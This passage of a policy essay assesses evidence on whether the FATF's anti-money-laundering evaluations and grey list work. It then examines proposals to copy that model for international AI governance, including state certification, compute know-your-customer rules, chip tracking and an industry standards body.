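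Detected money laundering cases rose by 31% in the evaluated countries. The researchers found no measurable change in corruption, fraud, human trafficking, drug overdoses, drug treatment or the retail prices of heroin and cocaine. If laundering had become much harder, dealers' costs should have risen, and some of the increase should have reached the street price.

The rise in cases shows that police and prosecutors changed what they did. It does not measure how much laundering took place, because a country expecting inspectors has good reason to open more cases. The flat crime figures do not prove failure either, because better detection raises recorded crime while deterrence lowers it, the data are noisy, and four years may be too short to see an effect. Criminals may also move their money to a laxer country, which would help the evaluated country but not the world as a whole.

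Some direct evidence suggests that enforcement can keep criminal money out of banks. Slutzky and colleagues (2020), cited by Fracassi and colleagues, found that after Colombia stepped up enforcement, criminal entities deposited less money and banks then lent less to unrelated businesses. But this was a national crackdown, so it does not show that an international list would have the same effect.

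Estimates that authorities intercept between 0.1 and 1.1% of criminal money come partly from Ronald Pol, a prominent critic of the whole system. Fracassi and colleagues cite that range alongside estimates of $3.1 trillion in illicit funds in 2023 and $200 to $400 billion a year in direct compliance costs. Together, these figures imply that authorities stop roughly $3 to $34 billion a year, far less than firms spend on compliance. All of these figures are uncertain, especially the estimate of illicit funds.

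Defenders reply that seizures are the wrong measure, because anti-laundering rules may also discourage crimes or force criminals into slower and more expensive methods. That is a fair point, but nobody has measured the deterrence, and it would have to be large to justify costs on this scale.

Sharman's work with Findley and Nielson casts doubt on whether banks apply the rules when dealing with prospective customers. Posing as fictitious customers, they sent banks around the world requests designed to arouse suspicion. Some messages named the FATF and asked for services that would break its standards. According to Case-Ruchala and Nance, naming it had no significant effect on whether banks replied or complied. Banks in the leading financial powers were among the least compliant.

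### Who else pays

The people most exposed to de-risking often have nothing to do with money laundering. A migrant sending $200 home depends on a money transfer company, which needs a bank account. Collin and colleagues report that many such companies in the United States, Britain and Australia lost their accounts. Australia's financial intelligence agency found that remittances to Somalia and five Asian countries fell in 2014 and 2015, and attributed the declines to de-risking.

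It is unclear how much of this the grey list causes, since banks also drop customers because of sanctions, fines or thin profits. The 7 to 10% fall in payments is not enough to tell, because transfer companies bundle many small remittances into a few large bank payments, and from year to year the number of payments a country receives is almost uncorrelated with the remittances it receives. The data would therefore miss a good deal of harm to migrants' families, and payments could also fall without families receiving less.

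Charities have a similar problem because they send money to places with wars and weak banks, which compliance departments treat as signs of risk. Aid organisations have told researchers that cautious banks make it harder to move funds abroad, but this evidence is mostly reports and surveys, not measured losses. Studies of official aid conflict. De Koker and colleagues (2023) linked grey listing to lower development assistance and less lending by multilateral banks. Case-Ruchala and Nance found a fall in World Bank aid only when they filled gaps in the data with estimated values, and the fall disappeared under their newer method.

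Some of the money that leaves banks probably travels by other routes, such as cash couriers, informal transfer networks or stablecoins. Kida and Paetzold found a slight rise in unexplained balance-of-payments entries when countries were listed, but it was too small to account for most of the fall in capital flows. Even a small shift works against the FATF's purpose, because investigators can trace bank transfers more easily than cash.

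Fracassi and colleagues found that a country's trade fell by 3.7% on average over the four years after a FATF evaluation, while foreign direct investment rose by 8.1%. They suggest that extra checks burden frequent small transactions most, whereas an investor building a factory goes through them once and values a cleaner financial system. These results are consistent with the estimated losses from listing, since most evaluated countries are never put on the grey list.

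Listing itself seems to hurt poorer countries more. In Lagarda and Verastegui's data, bank inflows fell by 2.1% of quarterly GDP in emerging and developing economies and by 0.9% in advanced ones. Countries that left the list recovered only 40 to 70% of the lost inflows, probably because a bank that has closed a correspondent account has to pay again to reopen it. If listing had cut B's inflows by $500 million a quarter, they would still be $150 to $300 million lower after B completed its action plan and left the list.

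## What AI governance proposals borrow from the FATF, and what carries over

Lax rules in one country can undermine strict rules in another, for AI as well as for banking. If country A makes its companies test powerful models for dangerous capabilities before release, a company can move to country B, where the rules are laxer, and people in A can still use its model over the internet. Since 2023, several writers have proposed closing this gap with institutions that copy parts of the FATF.

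### Certifying states instead of firms

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, set out a detailed scheme that they call jurisdictional certification. An international body certifies that a state's regulation meets a standard, instead of inspecting firms directly. This body, the International AI Organization, would borrow from the FATF and from the UN agencies for aviation and shipping. It would cover all AI except what states build for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. The scheme would work as follows:

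1. The organisation writes minimum standards with national regulators and companies.
2. Each state turns the standards into law. In one version, it licenses the development and release of models trained with more than about 10²⁴ calculations, the companies that train large models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. Data centres may not sell computing power to unlicensed companies, and they must report customers who train frontier models, meaning the most capable ones.
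3. The organisation assesses whether the state has these laws and can enforce them. This would probably include a test of results like the FATF's eleven Immediate Outcomes.
4. Certified states ban imports of products that contain AI from uncertified states. They can also refuse to export advanced chips and models to those states.
5. Optionally, a state must write these trade rules into its own law before it can be certified.

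If a company in jurisdiction B, which is uncertified, trained a speech model and a carmaker built it into a dashboard, the carmaker could not sell that car in jurisdiction A. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods.

The optional rule is meant to solve a common problem with sanctions, where each government waits for another to act first. Trade restrictions would apply by default, and governments would have to organise to avoid them. But such an agreement is harder to start, and if one large market left, others might follow. The scheme also goes well beyond the FATF's grey list and is closer to its countermeasures against Iran and North Korea.

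Trager and colleagues say that 76% of countries complied with the FATF's Recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, and offer this as evidence that the model works. Those figures measure whether countries have the required laws and powers. Trager and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that trends in money laundering itself are hard to assess.

Governments have not created such an organisation. In September 2026, twenty countries and the European Union called for work that would include exploring an international body "to set and enforce standards" (Pajhwok Afghan News, *20 countries call for international body to oversee AI*, 2026). Their leaders also urged mandatory safety testing and shared incident reporting (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

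### Proposals that take other parts

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) proposes four kinds of institution, according to the summary in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). One would set standards and monitor compliance, a role borrowed from the FATF and similar to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The others would assess the science, widen access to the technology and carry out safety research.

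Another group of proposals borrows the duties that anti-laundering rules place on banks. "Know-your-customer" rules would require cloud providers, which rent out computing power, to identify customers who buy large amounts of it. Heim and colleagues suggest the FATF as a model for how countries could co-ordinate oversight of computing power without a treaty. *Beyond Training* (2026) applies the comparison to the everyday use of finished models. It calls anti-laundering rules the closest of three analogues, partly because banks have shown that checking customers and transactions on a very large scale is feasible.

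In *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, Shankar suggests that the Hiroshima AI Process could grow as the FATF did, from a G7 initiative into a global network. The G7 launched the process in 2023, and it produced a set of principles and a code of conduct for organisations that use advanced AI. Under Shankar's proposal, national AI safety institutes would play the role of financial intelligence units, and regional bodies would adapt the standards. The G7 has moved slowly since 2023. When its leaders met AI executives in June 2026, they were still discussing whether to set common standards.

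Wagman (2026), in *The Pope and Anthropic agree*, would apply almost the whole FATF system to AI. Wagman, who used to chair the FATF's risk group, argues that finance is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control because private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure around the world, whereas nuclear weapons were state programmes with identifiable facilities. She proposes shared norms, criteria that test real-world results, independent expert panels that would judge companies as well as states, and market access for those who comply. She says that more than 120 countries have adopted the FATF's framework for cryptocurrency, though evaluators' ratings suggest that far fewer have done so adequately.

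In July 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited international financial standards, aviation rules and the IAEA when he proposed a US-led forum on AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would make AI available to the countries and companies that follow its rules. The FATF offers no such reward, since a country that does well in its evaluation just stays off the lists.

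### Can assessors check the standard?

FATF assessors can read a country's law and see whether it requires companies to register their owners. There is no equally clear test of whether an AI model is safe. The July 2026 Council on Foreign Relations article *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Models soon score near the maximum on existing tests, developers report results without saying how uncertain they are, and a certificate may no longer apply once the developer changes the system.

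An assessor could probably grade B's AI laws, as the FATF grades technical compliance, without testing any models. She can ask whether B licenses its developers, whether its regulator can demand access to a model, and whether it has ever refused a licence. Grading effectiveness would be much harder, because she would need to know whether the models B approved were safe. An AI body that started now would therefore mostly grade laws, as the FATF did for its first two decades, and it would have the same trouble with states that change their laws but not their practice.

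### Can they see the activity?

SiliconANGLE points out that inspectors can physically examine aircraft and enrichment plants, but outsiders can see little of the data centres where companies train frontier models. The FATF's assessors do not see money laundering either, and national authorities probably catch very little of it.

Trager and colleagues would deal with this by tracking chips. Only one party can hold a chip at a time, and a few companies dominate the supply of advanced ones. Data centres would account for every specialised chip they buy, and regulators could check that a developer had trained its model on the hardware it declared. If that worked, a large training run might be easier to find than laundered money, because a frontier model needs thousands of chips, while the dealer's €3,000 a week is hard to pick out from millions of ordinary payments.

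Trager and colleagues recognise that this approach has gaps. A developer could split its training between several data centres to stay below the reporting threshold, much as launderers split their cash into small deposits. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed, and running a copied model takes far less computing power than training one.

Secrecy is a bigger problem for AI than for banking. An inspector who learns enough about a frontier model to judge it may also learn how to build one. Under the certification scheme, national regulators would therefore inspect their own companies and act as a "firewall" between those companies and the international body. But the international assessors would then depend on what each state chose to show them, as FATF assessors do.

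### Who would play the part of the banks?

Banks enforce the FATF's standards because they fear fines and because many accounts earn too little to justify extra checks. A cloud provider could check its customers in a similar way, since it knows who they are and how much computing power they buy.

But many developers don't need a cloud provider. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, there is no intermediary when a developer runs computations on its own premises. Some companies, such as Google, both build frontier models and rent out computing power, so for their own models they would be both the bank and the customer. Even an independent provider might hesitate to enforce the rules, because a developer that rents thousands of chips is one of its best customers, whereas a bank loses little by closing a small correspondent account.

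Trager and colleagues have a partial answer. A developer with its own data centre still has to get chips from a supplier, and suppliers could refuse to sell to buyers in uncertified states. However, unlike a bank, which sees every payment, a chip supplier deals with the buyer only until delivery, so the state has to do the monitoring itself after that.

People can also avoid the intermediaries. According to *Beyond Training*, the financial system copes with informal transfers and cryptocurrency only because countries co-ordinate through the FATF, mutual evaluations and the Egmont Group, a network of financial intelligence units. Co-ordination between AI providers would likewise help if one provider refused a customer who then tried another, but it would do little about a model that people have already downloaded.

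### Listing country B and listing a superpower

Suppose an AI counterpart of the FATF puts country B on a grey list because B's regulator has licensed every applicant without checking any of them. B is a mid-sized economy with no large data centres. Its leading developer rents 4,000 chips in country A at $2 per chip per hour, or about $70 million a year.

If the list worked like the FATF's, A's cloud provider could keep the developer as a customer. It might ask what the developer is training, delay the developer's orders while it checks the answers, and charge 10% more. The developer would then be paying an extra $7 million a year, which would give it a reason to complain to B's government. Under export rules like those of Trager and colleagues, the provider might have to cut the developer off completely. B would then probably change its law quickly, as the Philippines did before a FATF plenary.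 But if the rules also covered finished models, B's hospitals could lose software they depended on, even though they had never trained a model, just as migrants and charities lose access to banks that drop them.

Now suppose the body lists the United States for the same reason. American developers mostly use data centres run by American companies, so the cloud providers would have to enforce the list against their own country's industry. Foreign governments could ban American AI products, but most would probably find an excuse not to, because their own companies and hospitals would lose access to those products.

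China would also have little reason to give way. The United States and China are already competing over semiconductors, as GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) describes. Trager and colleagues note that existing export restrictions depend on more than safety, so certification alone would not entitle a country to chips. If the United States withholds chips for strategic reasons, China loses little more by being listed and cannot count on getting chips by complying.

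These cases are hypothetical, but they fit Morse's argument that market enforcement works on countries that compete for capital. Shankar also doubts that the lists would transfer easily, because the G7 countries would have to agree much more closely on AI policy and data protection before restricting another country's access to AI or cloud services. Even if a list never applied to a superpower, it could still stop American or Chinese developers from escaping their own regulators by moving to B.

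### Will the leading states accept judgement?

The United States and China both undergo FATF evaluations, so in one sense powerful countries already accept its judgement. But the US made its exemption for company owners permanent while its latest evaluation was under way.

Countries would probably find it harder to agree on AI than on nuclear weapons. The great powers all wanted to stop other countries from getting them, which helped them agree on the IAEA. Trager and colleagues see less common ground on AI, where a government might use an evaluation to learn about a rival's best companies. They suggest reserving board seats for the most advanced AI states, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. Another option is to start with a small club of countries that trust one another, though it would have less legitimacy. The FATF grew this way from sixteen members, but the Hiroshima process has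 so far left out China.

GCSP argues that the major powers are beginning to agree on the most catastrophic risks. Wagman thinks an understanding between the United States and China is essential but would need the support of a wider coalition. If she is right, peer evaluation could help maintain such an understanding but probably could not produce one.

### Is the cycle fast enough?

The FATF takes about six years to evaluate all its members. In 2023, Trager and colleagues reported that AI models were doubling in size every ten months. At that rate, models would grow almost 150-fold between one evaluation of a country and the next. A single evaluation also takes more than a year, and a frontier developer may release several models in that time.

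An AI body could review some things more often than others. A regulator's independence and staffing levels change slowly, so reviewing them every few years might be enough. Technical thresholds need to be updated much more often, which is easier when there is no treaty to amend. *Beyond Training* adds that authorities adjust the reporting thresholds for banks instead of fixing them in law.

National legislation would still be a bottleneck, as it has been for the FATF's rules on cryptocurrency. Trager and colleagues suggest that the international standards could require states to adopt regulation that can change quickly. For example, a parliament might let its AI regulator update the thresholds without a new law each time.

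### Inspectors or an industry body

Some critics would prefer a treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals that include a framework convention and a multinational consortium, and recommends a conditional AI safety treaty. The case for direct inspection is that a state may be a poor judge of its own companies. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared its inspectors to a lift company's and argued that a sign saying the building's owner had checked the lift would be less credible.

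The FATF's record is another reason to want inspectors. Most laundered money gets through, but the financial system survives because each transaction does limited harm. If a single AI model could cause a catastrophe, an oversight system that missed even a few dangerous models might not be good enough.

Trager and colleagues reply that IAEA inspections verify declarations only from states without nuclear weapons, while the most advanced AI developers are in the most powerful states. The IAEA also refers violations to the UN Security Council, where the process is slow and political. They also cite Hoffman and colleagues (2022), who found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects and that those with trade provisions were much more likely to succeed. That finding supports their import and export rules more than it supports the FATF's grey list, which has no trade provisions.

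The main alternative under discussion in 2026 was an industry body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed that developers submit their models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Testing would be voluntary at first and later a condition of release in the United States. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a similar White House draft then failed to win enough support within the administration, and that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body by early 2027 but had not said what enforcement powers it would have.

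Such a body would have the engineers and the access to models that a panel of foreign officials would lack, and it could act within weeks. Its independence is more doubtful. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares it to the credit-rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, took fees from the issuers they rated. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the head of Cohere, a Canadian developer, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel". Governments in Europe and Asia may also hesitate to let an American industry body set international standards.

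The two models could work together. Industry engineers could develop the tests, and a body like the FATF could check whether each state makes its developers take them. Without that check, a developer in B could decline to take the tests. Brookings, a Washington think tank, urges the G7 to accept the companies' offer of standards, but with changes that make the standards enforceable, and cites the creation of the FATF in 1989 as a precedent. National governments would still have to write the standards into law, as they do with the FATF's.
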